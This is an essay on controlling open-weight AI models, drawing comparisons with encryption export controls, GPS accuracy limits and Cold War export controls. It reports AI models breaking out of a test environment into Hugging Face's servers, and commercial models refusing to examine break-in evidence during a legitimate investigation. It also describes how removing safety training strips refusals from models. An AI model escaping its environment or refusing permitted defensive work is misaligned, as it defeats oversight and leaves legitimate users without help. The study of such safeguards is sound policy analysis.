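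Police can hack many more suspects at once when those suspects rely on one supplier. EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging, largely to criminals, and had about 60,000 users. In the spring of 2020, French police, working with Dutch colleagues, put software on the phones that copied messages before they were encrypted. By June 2023, Europol, the EU's police agency, was attributing more than 6,500 arrests to the operation. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone company, ANOM, which led to more than 800 arrests in 2021.

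EncroChat's customers were motivated users in Vermeer's sense, and they had paid a lot for strong encryption. The police could reach them all at once because they had bought it from the same company.

### Britain's orders to Apple

Some governments prefer that companies keep a way to read encrypted data for them. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", which can require it to stay able to remove encryption it has applied itself. The authorities still need a separate warrant to obtain anyone's data.

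The dispute with Apple is about Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps the encryption keys for stored files on users' own devices (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Apple therefore cannot read those files, even if a court orders it to. Without the setting, Apple holds the keys to much of what its customers store.

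In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain, which Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026) attributes to the government's order. Martin says Apple withdrew it from all British users. American politicians objected loudly because the demand could have exposed Americans' files too. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The new order covers only users in the UK, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026).

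Apple had challenged the government early in 2025 before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal dismissed that claim after circumstances changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026. Campaigners including Privacy International and Liberty have also brought a claim. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, which ministers had refused to admit for almost two years. It did not rule on whether the notice was lawful. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), record that the parties hope for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

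So far the British government has weakened the protection available to the whole country without having to show in court that it had the right to do so. But its power has limits. It narrowed its demand after American pressure, and British users can still keep files from Apple by encrypting them with other software before uploading them.

### Australia's law and the European Union's talks

Australia passed a comparable law, the Assistance and Access Act, in December 2018. Agencies can ask a company for voluntary help, order it to give help it can already give, or, with ministers' approval, order it to build a new capability. The law forbids any order that would create a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology, but allows a weakness introduced only into devices connected with a particular person. Critics replied that a company often cannot weaken one person's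 devices without risking a systemic weakness. In April 2024 the head of Australia's domestic intelligence agency was still publicly asking technology companies for access to encrypted messages under warrant, which suggests that the law had not settled the matter.

The European Union has debated a regulation against child sexual abuse, which opponents call "Chat Control", since 2022. The European Commission's original proposal included scanning encrypted messages, but in November 2025 the member governments dropped a general duty to scan all private messages, according to a report that Tsai (2025) quotes in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. In July 2026 the EU adopted temporary rules that let companies scan messages voluntarily until April 2028. The rules exempt end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial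 chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

The permanent law was still under negotiation in early December 2026. By late November the negotiators had provisionally left end-to-end encrypted content out of it, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). But a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the governments' side, would remove the explicit protection for such content from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning, Reuter reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026). Client-side scanning works however strong the encryption is, because software on the phone inspects a message before encrypting it.

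The European Parliament wants compulsory scanning orders aimed at suspects instead of voluntary scanning of everyone. Reuter lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as companies that currently scan voluntarily. Breyer (2026), a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators had planned to finish by 8 December, though Reuter thought it far from certain that they would.

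### Companies, devices and defaults

None of these measures stops a competent programmer from writing an encryption program or a determined person from using one. Governments lost that control in the 1990s and have not got it back. They can still regulate companies with offices, revenue and customers in their territory, and through those companies they can affect the devices people buy and their default settings. Governments can regulate a company that hosts an AI model for the same reason.

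That covers a lot of people, because most never change a setting, as the NSA recognised in the 1990s. In a 2018 essay that Martin describes, two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, argued similarly that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew the authorities had access to one. EncroChat is evidence against this, since its customers had gone looking for something more secure than an ordinary phone. It is also evidence that people who switch may all end up on the same service.

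### Are the substitutes weaker, or worse?

Law-enforcement agencies object that these powers are a poor replacement for what they lost. When Apple and Google announced default encryption for phones in 2014, James Comey, then FBI director, complained that this would "allow people to place themselves beyond the law", as Kehl and colleagues report. A company cannot hand over a key it does not have, and hacking is slow and expensive. The agencies have lost access in some cases, but they have been bad at showing how many. The FBI said it had failed to get into nearly 7,800 phones in a single year, then admitted in 2018 that it had overcounted. The Washington Post put the true figure at between 1,000 and 2,000.

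Security researchers, by contrast, complain that the substitutes are too dangerous. Whittaker argues that nobody can weaken a network in one country without weakening it everywhere. This argument applies best to messaging services, where a conversation is only as private as its less protected end. It applies less well to iCloud storage, since Apple could withdraw a feature in Britain and keep it elsewhere. But British users still lost protection against thieves and foreign spies, as well as their own government.

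The harm a government power does also depends on what it requires. Ordering a company to hand over data it already stores creates little new risk, but hacking gives governments a reason to leave software flaws unrepaired. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years until somebody stole its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later, criminals used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

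Built-in access also creates a risk that outsiders will use it. In late 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several US telephone carriers and copied data, including information that police had requested under court orders. That December, the US government's cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging.

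## How far model weights resemble encryption software

Foreign companies could sell strong encryption in the 1990s because the mathematics was public and a finished program cost almost nothing to copy. Model weights are almost as cheap to copy, but nobody can recreate a leading model from a published paper. Weights also age differently from ciphers, and one person can do more harm with weights than with encryption software.

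| | Encryption program | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Making a copy | Almost free | Almost free, though the largest files are slow to download |
| Making an equivalent | One programmer with a published description | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, far less a few years later |
| Running it | Any computer | Anything from a laptop to a rack of specialised chips |
| Going out of date | Decades for a good cipher | Months, though the model keeps its abilities |
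| Need for other users | High for messages, none for stored files | Low |
| Use in attacks | Limited | Substantial |

### Copying and rebuilding

Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would take about two and a half days to download at 100 megabits a second, an ordinary home connection speed. That is slow compared with PGP, but the download adds almost nothing to the cost.

Model weights are much harder to rebuild than encryption software. According to Corgea's *The crypto wars are back this time over AI models*, the code for RSA, a public-key method, is so short that activists printed it on T-shirts. A good student could write a working program from a published description, although writing a secure one took more skill. Weights are far longer and harder to read. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source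 code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly give instructions to machines. In a mocking post of the same title, the security engineer Alec Muffett predicted that people would be printing weights on T-shirts by 2026. At two characters per weight and 3,000 characters per page, Kimi K3 would fill nearly two billion pages, too many to export as a book. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which fought the encryption controls in court, still thinks limits on access to AI models raise the same free-speech concerns.

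Anyone without the model weights has to train their own model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite projections that each leading model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. They add that a newcomer needs know-how that the top laboratories have built up and that money alone does not buy.

Matching an older model is much easier. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better training methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls about 23-fold in three years, so matching a model that cost $50 million in 2023 would take about $2 million of computing in 2026, even if chips got no cheaper.

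Withholding weights therefore denies them to everybody else until a rival pays to catch up, whereas if Zimmermann had withheld PGP, somebody else would have written a similar program. Catching up may not take long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, and Özcan and colleagues describe the gap as only a few months. Unlike publishing a cipher, which mostly gives away an idea, publishing weights gives away the result of all that spending.

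### Age, other users and attacks

The US government adopted its current standard cipher, AES, in 2001, and it is still widely used. Newer models overtake a leading AI model within a year or so, although the older model remains as capable as it was at release.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers examined Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026. The model completed an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times in ten. Every copy of Kimi K3 will keep this ability, even after newer models far surpass it. Companies can make the ability less useful by fixing weaknesses in their networks. People can't be protected against a pathogen as quickly, so a model that could help someone make one would probably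 stay dangerous for longer.

Faster computers gradually enabled intelligence agencies to read some of the messages that weak encryption had hidden from them, but cheaper computers will make large open-weight models affordable for more people. Hardware costs have been falling by about 30 per cent a year, according to figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). If that continues, the equipment for running a given model will cost about a sixth as much after five years.

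Encrypted messaging is useful only if the recipient has it too, but someone with a single copy of a model and the hardware to run it can use all its abilities alone. Model users do benefit from one another's work. Gomes notes that the hosting site Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, many of them altered versions of others.

The other large difference is that AI models can find ways to break into computers, which encryption cannot do. Encryption mostly protects, although criminals hide behind it and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files. TechnoLlama's *Fable and the impending AI cold war* points out that a model's ability to find flaws for defence cannot be separated from its ability to find them for attack. Mozilla used one of Anthropic's models to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in a single version of Firefox, according to Scientific American's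 *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent against about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, though only a few of the break-ins succeeded.

In the 1990s the National Research Council concluded that wider use of encryption did more good than harm. The same may be true of many open-weight models, but this has to be shown for each level of ability. Vermeer thinks the security risks of spreading encryption were probably smaller than those now being discussed for AI.

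### Will restriction fail again?

In *America Should Out-Open China*, Coin Center, an American group that campaigns for cryptocurrency, compares restricted AI with the Clipper chip, which criminals and hostile states were never going to use. An incident in July 2026 supports the comparison. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial models, but they refused to process the evidence because it contained attack code. The company finished the investigation with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

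This is strong evidence that defenders need models they control, but weaker evidence that restriction is futile. In 1993 a criminal who avoided Clipper could use encryption as good as anyone's. An attacker who avoids hosted AI today is limited to open-weight models, and the best of them was well behind the closed models at hacking in the July tests. While that gap lasts, a government can still deny attackers some hacking capability by limiting access to the most capable models.

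Coin Center also answers an objection it attributes to Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, that leading models cost too much to give away. It argues that the internet also needed enormous investment in cables and data centres, yet its basic protocols stayed open and companies made their money from services built on top. That is a plausible account of how someone might pay for open models. But the high cost also means that only a few organisations can train leading models, and a government can regulate a few organisations far more easily than every programmer.

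Muffett thinks the closest precedent for model weights is Unix, an operating system that belonged to AT&T. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, Muffett recalls that universities could see its source code only under severe legal restrictions, but people largely ignored these and secretly shared copies. By about 1995, Linux, a free system that worked much like Unix, had become a credible replacement, and the secrecy no longer mattered. Muffett expects the same to happen to AI companies that depend on guarding their weights.

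The Unix story shows that a free rival can make a secret worthless without anyone stealing it. But the kind of volunteers who wrote Linux cannot pay for a leading model. Muffett's prediction depends on companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek continuing to spend heavily on models they give away, and on their governments continuing to let them. The prediction is also about commercial advantage, and a government might reasonably want to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for two years even if the developer's lead was certain to disappear.

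Woodward and Rogoyski take a more guarded view. They write that open-weight models "raise the same problem in a new form", since export controls work poorly on anything people can copy for almost nothing. They also argue that controls weaken as experts move abroad and take their knowledge with them. This applies even to weights that never leak, but it happens much more slowly than a download because it depends on people changing jobs and on construction projects.

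### Servers and chips as points of control

Corgea, a security company, believes that restriction mostly handicaps defenders, but concedes that the analogy with encryption fails for a hosted model, which has "a real chokepoint". Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic took its two models offline within hours of the June order. Large software companies were a similar chokepoint for encryption, and the export rules did affect their products. But Microsoft could not have switched off a program that was already on its customers' computers.

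Publishing the weights removes that chokepoint, but others may remain. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) describe AI as a stack of components, from computing power to labour, that different parties control, and therefore object to treating it as simply open or closed. A government that has lost control of one component may still be able to regulate another.

Gomes argues that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", and so expects attempts to stop their distribution to fail as the encryption controls did. Gomes proposes building verification into the chips that run the weights instead. In this view, restricting downloads without offering an alternative would push users towards foreign providers and private machines that nobody monitors.

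The first half of this argument is sound for weights that are already public. It goes too far for unreleased weights, because a developer can keep them on a guarded server and nobody can write a substitute from a textbook. The second half depends on the size of the model. Gomes describes free tools that run compressed models on ordinary computers, which a rule covering only specialised chips would miss. Vermeer similarly warns that controlling hardware may not work if people can make dangerous models with general-purpose equipment.

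### Nuclear technology, genetic engineering and the internet

Vermeer compares encryption with three other technologies, and encryption is the only one of the four without a physical asset to control.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
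| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that physical scarcity matters. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Dozens became capable of building them, but only ten have acquired them, and South Africa later gave its weapons up. Governments also tried to keep the science secret, but they could not undo leaks, and a determined country could repeat the research. They therefore concentrated on controlling fissile material, tests and missiles.

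The comparison between AI chips and fissile material works much better for training a model than for using one. Each new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, whereas any number of people can use the same trained model file if they have enough hardware to run it.

Genetic engineering shows that physical assets are not enough. In the early 1970s scientists worried that modified microbes might cause cancer, and many voluntarily stopped their experiments. Researchers everywhere observed the pause, and in 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on rules for resuming work. The technique needed no rare material, but the researchers were few and agreed about the danger. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from gene-edited embryos, in breach of Chinese regulations. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it. Gene editing still required laboratories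 and patients, but the field had grown, its commercial stakes had risen, and its members no longer agreed on the limits. AI developers today look more like the gene-editing researchers of 2018 than the genetic engineers of the 1970s.

The internet is less informative about scarcity, because the US government chose to leave most decisions to engineers. It did once ask the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards, to make lawful wiretapping easier, but the engineers refused.

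### CoCom's export controls

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", although people complained throughout the Cold War that it did not. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and of its 17 members only the United States controlled what buyers did with goods after the first sale.

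In the worst scandal, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer controls for machine tools. The Norwegian paperwork described them as spare parts for a civilian factory, and the Japanese paperwork as older models that CoCom did not restrict. The suppliers adjusted the software on site between 1982 and 1984. Soviet submarines became quieter and harder to find.

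Galeev and Sastry do not estimate how far Soviet computing would have got without the controls, and Soviet disorganisation was partly responsible for the shortfall. A truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Olympic committee might all bid for the same smuggled IBM machine. They had to compete because each machine could go to only one buyer, so CoCom's controls could leak for decades and still leave the Soviet Union short of computers. Controls on weights can't withstand leaks in the same way, because one leaked copy can supply everyone who has the hardware to run it.

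### The GPS accuracy limit

Physical control does not guarantee that a restriction will last, as the US government's limit on civilian GPS accuracy showed. The government owned every satellite. It feared that enemies would use GPS to guide weapons, so it added errors to the satellites' clock signals and position data under a policy called Selective Availability. Military receivers could subtract the errors and were accurate to 16 metres, while civilian receivers were accurate to about 100 metres.

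*GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) describes how users got around the errors the government added to GPS signals. Two receivers close together have almost the same error, so someone who puts one at a precisely surveyed spot can measure its error and radio a correction to the other. If GPS places the surveyed receiver 80 metres too far east, it probably places a nearby ship 80 metres too far east as well. (Real systems correct the distance to each satellite separately.) In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration awarded a $475 million contract for a national network to remove these errors while another part of the government was still adding them.

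A 1994 study forecast that GPS equipment sales over ten years would be $42 billion with the limit on civilian GPS accuracy and $64 billion without it. The limit also affected soldiers. The army had so few military receivers in the 1991 Gulf War that soldiers asked their parents to mail them civilian ones, whose accuracy the Pentagon was reducing. President Clinton ended the policy in May 2000, a few months after the encryption limits were lifted. By then the Pentagon could jam GPS in a particular war zone instead.

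Porteous and Kaplan regard Selective Availability as a useful temporary measure because the military used the time to develop replacements. They also point out that the encrypted military signal held up much better than the deliberately inaccurate civilian one. People could work on correcting the civilian signal because they had access to it, whereas encryption withheld the military signal altogether. Built-in safeguards on an open-weight model have the same weakness as the civilian signal, since the user already has everything the safeguard is meant to hold back.

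Woodward and Rogoyski call the parallel between GPS and leading AI models "close", but for another reason. American control of GPS worried even allies enough that they built their own systems. European governments paid for Galileo, while China developed BeiDou and Russia restored its older GLONASS network. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. A government that withholds AI models may similarly encourage other countries to pay for alternatives, including open-weight ones.

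### Which lessons carry over

Physical scarcity clearly helps, chiefly because it lets a control survive leaks, but it does not fully explain which controls last. GPS was under complete physical control, yet the limit on its accuracy was still abandoned. Genetic engineers in the 1970s kept to their pause even though hardly anything they needed was scarce. There are also only a handful of cases, and Vermeer chose four of them because people were already proposing them as models for AI.

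The encryption lesson that applies most directly to model weights is that the availability of foreign products undermined American export limits, though this took most of a decade. Strong Chinese open-weight models already exist, so an American rule that applied only to American developers would face the objection about foreign availability from the start. Vermeer's advice to avoid setting national security against economic strength also applies.

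The belief that anyone can rebuild what a government restricts does not apply to the most capable models. Governments also had years to adapt to encryption because people adopted it slowly. They can't count on having that time with a dangerous model, which could do serious damage even with very few users.

Vermeer suggests borrowing from nuclear governance if AI is dangerous and needs scarce resources, and from the governance of genetic engineering, which relies on shared norms, if AI is dangerous and cheap. A single open-weight model can move from the first case to the second. In its first year, running it may take equipment that only companies and governments own, so rules on that equipment will cover most of its users. As hardware gets cheaper, those rules will cover fewer of them, and the weights will still be available.

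## Usage monitoring and safeguards after weights are downloaded

Every request to a hosted model goes through the host's servers, so the host can see what each customer is doing. Most of the host's power to stop misuse depends on this. Someone who runs a downloaded copy on their own machine sends nothing to the developer, so the developer can't see what they ask.

### What a host can see and do

Each request to a hosted model is tied to an account. The host may know only the account's payment card, or it may verify its customers' identities, as Anthropic does under the Claude policy that Zhang cites. Software can screen the request before the model answers, and the answer before the user gets it. This software is often a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories such as dangerous and harmless chemistry. The host can also keep a log and look for patterns across several days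 or accounts. Sometimes that is the only way to detect someone planning harm who asks for help in pieces that each look innocent.

A host that finds abuse can slow down or ban the account, tell the police, or change the service for everyone. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded in October to large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities. Anthropic stopped users from altering conversation history, which made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning, and strengthened the isolation between its models. Customers could not go back to the old version of the service.

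Companies that host models miss some abuse. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service. But a developer can detect such an attack and cut off the attacker's access, and it can do neither to someone who has downloaded the model. Hosting companies also block people they should help, as Hugging Face found in July when commercial models refused to examine the evidence of a break-in.

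Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company rather than on their own machines. The company then has some of the powers the developer gave up by releasing the weights.

| Step | Developer's own service | Cloud company running a downloaded copy | User's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking who the customer is | Developer can | Cloud company can | Nobody does |
| Logging and screening requests | Developer can | Cloud company can, if it operates the model itself | Only the user can |
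| Banning an abuser | Works until the abuser opens another account | Works until the abuser finds another host | Impossible |
| Fixing a flaw | Reaches everyone | Reaches that company's customers, once it installs the fix | Up to the user |
| Withdrawing the model | Complete | One host at a time | Impossible |

An industry letter defending open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". It argues against prohibition mainly on the grounds that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

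### Making safeguards last

A developer's own filters run on its servers, so a downloaded model keeps only the safeguards in its weights. Further training can cheaply remove the refusals that a developer trains into a model. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that this sometimes takes only minutes. It describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that the refusals were gone but not whether the answer would have worked.

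Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive later changes to the weights. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous material while aiming to leave everything else intact. These methods have worked poorly so far. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that people could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred training steps (rounds of adjusting the weights), and often fewer. Users can even do this unintentionally, since circuit breaking quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained protected models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. They did not test TAR, another well-known method, partly because earlier studies had found that it resisted attacks badly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

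O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford had more success by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. If the model never acquired the knowledge, an attacker has to supply it.

Their filter worked in two stages. A program first checked each document against a list of terms such as "pathogen". Documents containing at least two of the terms went to a classifier, which judged whether the text dealt with biology that could help someone make a weapon. More than 90 per cent of the documents passed the first check and didn't need the classifier, so the filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document the list caught, about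 8 per cent of the main training text.

The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on the unfiltered text. It tested them on questions about biology that is harmless but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. The filtered models scored much lower on these questions and no worse on unrelated subjects. The team next tried to train the missing biology into the filtered models. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as models with the best earlier safeguards.

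This protection is weaker than it sounds. Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect an attacker to run short of good training text instead. The test questions and documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to prepare, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That is a real obstacle for an amateur but a much smaller one for a state laboratory, whose scientists could write the material themselves.

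A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied documents used together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a user who can find the documents may not need the model. That is fair for a small model, but a much stronger one might draw conclusions from the documents that the user could not.

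The experiment's other weakness is its small scale. The team stopped training its models once they answered half the biology questions correctly, and guessing would have got a quarter of the multiple-choice ones right. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a model that size might use the ordinary biology left in its training data to work out some of what a filter had removed. Filtering is also probably better at keeping knowledge out of a model than skills. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful model, but much of what makes a model good at breaking into computers also makes it good at programming.

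### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Toh and Jain object that safety tests of a released model indicate little about the altered versions a criminal would use. OpenAI tried to meet this objection before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers made the most dangerous version they could of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and tested it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

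The researchers imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good data and a computing budget of several million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training tools to produce a version that almost never refused a request. They then tried to improve its abilities in biology and hacking to see whether either would reach what OpenAI calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

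The altered model scored substantially higher on biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it beat o3 on that one by a single point. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

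Hacking scores hardly changed. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded at all on five simulated computer networks without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network probably could not.

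OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, and OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights.

The study also provides evidence on filtering. OpenAI screened hazardous biology text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some related material. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that halving. O'Brien and colleagues saw a large effect from filtering, while OpenAI saw almost none. This may be because O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their list flagged, whereas OpenAI mostly reduced the amount of material. The two teams also used different models and tests, so the comparison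 is loose.

This method is clearly better than counting how often the released version refuses, but it has gaps, which Wallace and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Their training data were limited and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and most of the biology tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. They did not give the rival open models the same treatment, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated how far gpt-oss advanced beyond them.

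A more serious problem with comparing models to rivals is that many small additions can together bring open-weight models to a dangerous level, even if no single release looks like a mistake. Wallace and colleagues warn that this can happen if every developer asks only whether its model adds much to what is already public, and say developers should consider absolute risk too. OpenAI's first question, whether the model reached High, concerns absolute risk. Its second question compares the model with other open models, so it becomes easier to answer favourably with every competitor's release.

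OpenAI's tests also covered only what an attacker could do in August 2025. The weights will still be available when people have better training methods and tools, which no test before release can include. A developer could leave a margin for future improvement, but nobody can reliably say how large it should be.

### Safety margins in 2026

OpenAI's conclusion depended on gpt-oss being some way below the danger threshold, and that margin has been shrinking. In July 2025, shortly before the release, OpenAI had already started treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A developer can still monitor a hosted product at that level and ban users. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic added that ruling out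 the next level of danger might soon be difficult or impossible. A developer that can't rule out danger in a closed model has little basis for declaring an equally capable open one safe.

Hacking ability has also improved. In 2025, the altered gpt-oss could not complete an attack on any of its simulated networks unaided, while in July 2026 Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated network in one attempt out of ten. The networks were different, so the results don't measure the improvement exactly. But Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability.

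Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that biology will favour attackers even more. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, he writes that capable models may make it quick to turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence takes years to produce. He calls for rigorous testing before release to settle such questions, and says that Anthropic is not advocating a ban on open weights as a category. The OpenAI study is one example of how such testing could be done. Such testing is expensive, and a developer that does not want to know the results can skip it unless a government requires it.

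### Who runs the downloaded models

Holding all of Kimi K3 in memory takes about 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Compression can reduce that number considerably, but few people have even ten such chips at home, so most users of a model that size will send their requests to someone else's servers. Users of a model that fits on a laptop don't need to rent anything.

It is hard to say how much open-weight use passes through such companies. The best-known figures come from *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, an article from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In a study the firm did with OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models, Chinese open models accounted for as much as 30 per cent of AI use in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter cannot count requests that never leave a private machine. The same article puts downloads of Qwen, a family of models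 from the Chinese company Alibaba, at more than 700 million by January 2026. But one company's automated systems may download the same file repeatedly, and a single copy on a server may serve thousands of people. Neither figure gives the share of use that a rule on hosts would cover. That share is probably very high for models like Kimi K3 and low for those that run on a laptop.

Where a company operates the model, a government could require it to identify customers, keep logs, screen requests and report serious abuse, which is most of what a developer does on its own service. This would restore much of the monitoring that the developer gave up. These requirements wouldn't cover a company that only rents out machines, since the customer installs the model and the company doesn't normally look at what runs on it. A government could still require that company to identify its customers, much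 as some proposals would for people who rent chips to train models, but this would be less useful than knowing what customers asked the model.

Sites that distribute weights can remove the files. Exact copies are easy to spot because identical files have the same fingerprint, a short value calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one number in the weights changes the fingerprint, and fine-tuning or compressing a model changes many. To identify a modified copy, the site has to rely on the uploader's description, the model's structure or complaints from other people. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, so it would probably miss some modified copies.

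Toh and Jain propose that sites should also identify who downloads certain models. Under their scheme, small models for teaching would stay open to everyone, more capable ones might require registration and identity checks, and the most capable would never be downloadable. Registration gives investigators a list of the first people to receive the file, but not of those who got copies from them, so it would help most in the weeks after a release.

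### Forbidding hosts to carry unapproved models

MacCarthy would go further and have the government ban any model, open or closed, that fails a mandatory safety assessment. The proposal targets dangerous models rather than Chinese ones, a distinction MacCarthy also made ten days earlier in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). By contrast, the administration's safety reviews in the summer of 2026 were voluntary and apparently left out open-weight models altogether.

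The usual objection to such a ban is that it can't be enforced. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights are "shared globally in minutes" and that only law-abiding Americans would lose access. MacCarthy replies that people download models from sites such as Hugging Face or use them on servers belonging to companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. A banned model would still be available in the places where people trade stolen card numbers, but most companies avoid those places. Governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images knowing that some people will break the law, and MacCarthy thinks they are right to.

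This argument is convincing for ordinary users. The comparison with abuse images is less exact, because many people would have a legitimate reason to want a capable model that had failed a test for one kind of danger, while nobody has a legitimate reason to want abuse images. They would press for exemptions, and some would deserve them. MacCarthy also concedes that offshore hosts are a serious gap, and would close it through cooperation with other countries, especially China. The United States and China already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scams. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American list of dangerous models would often include products from companies that Beijing wants to succeed.

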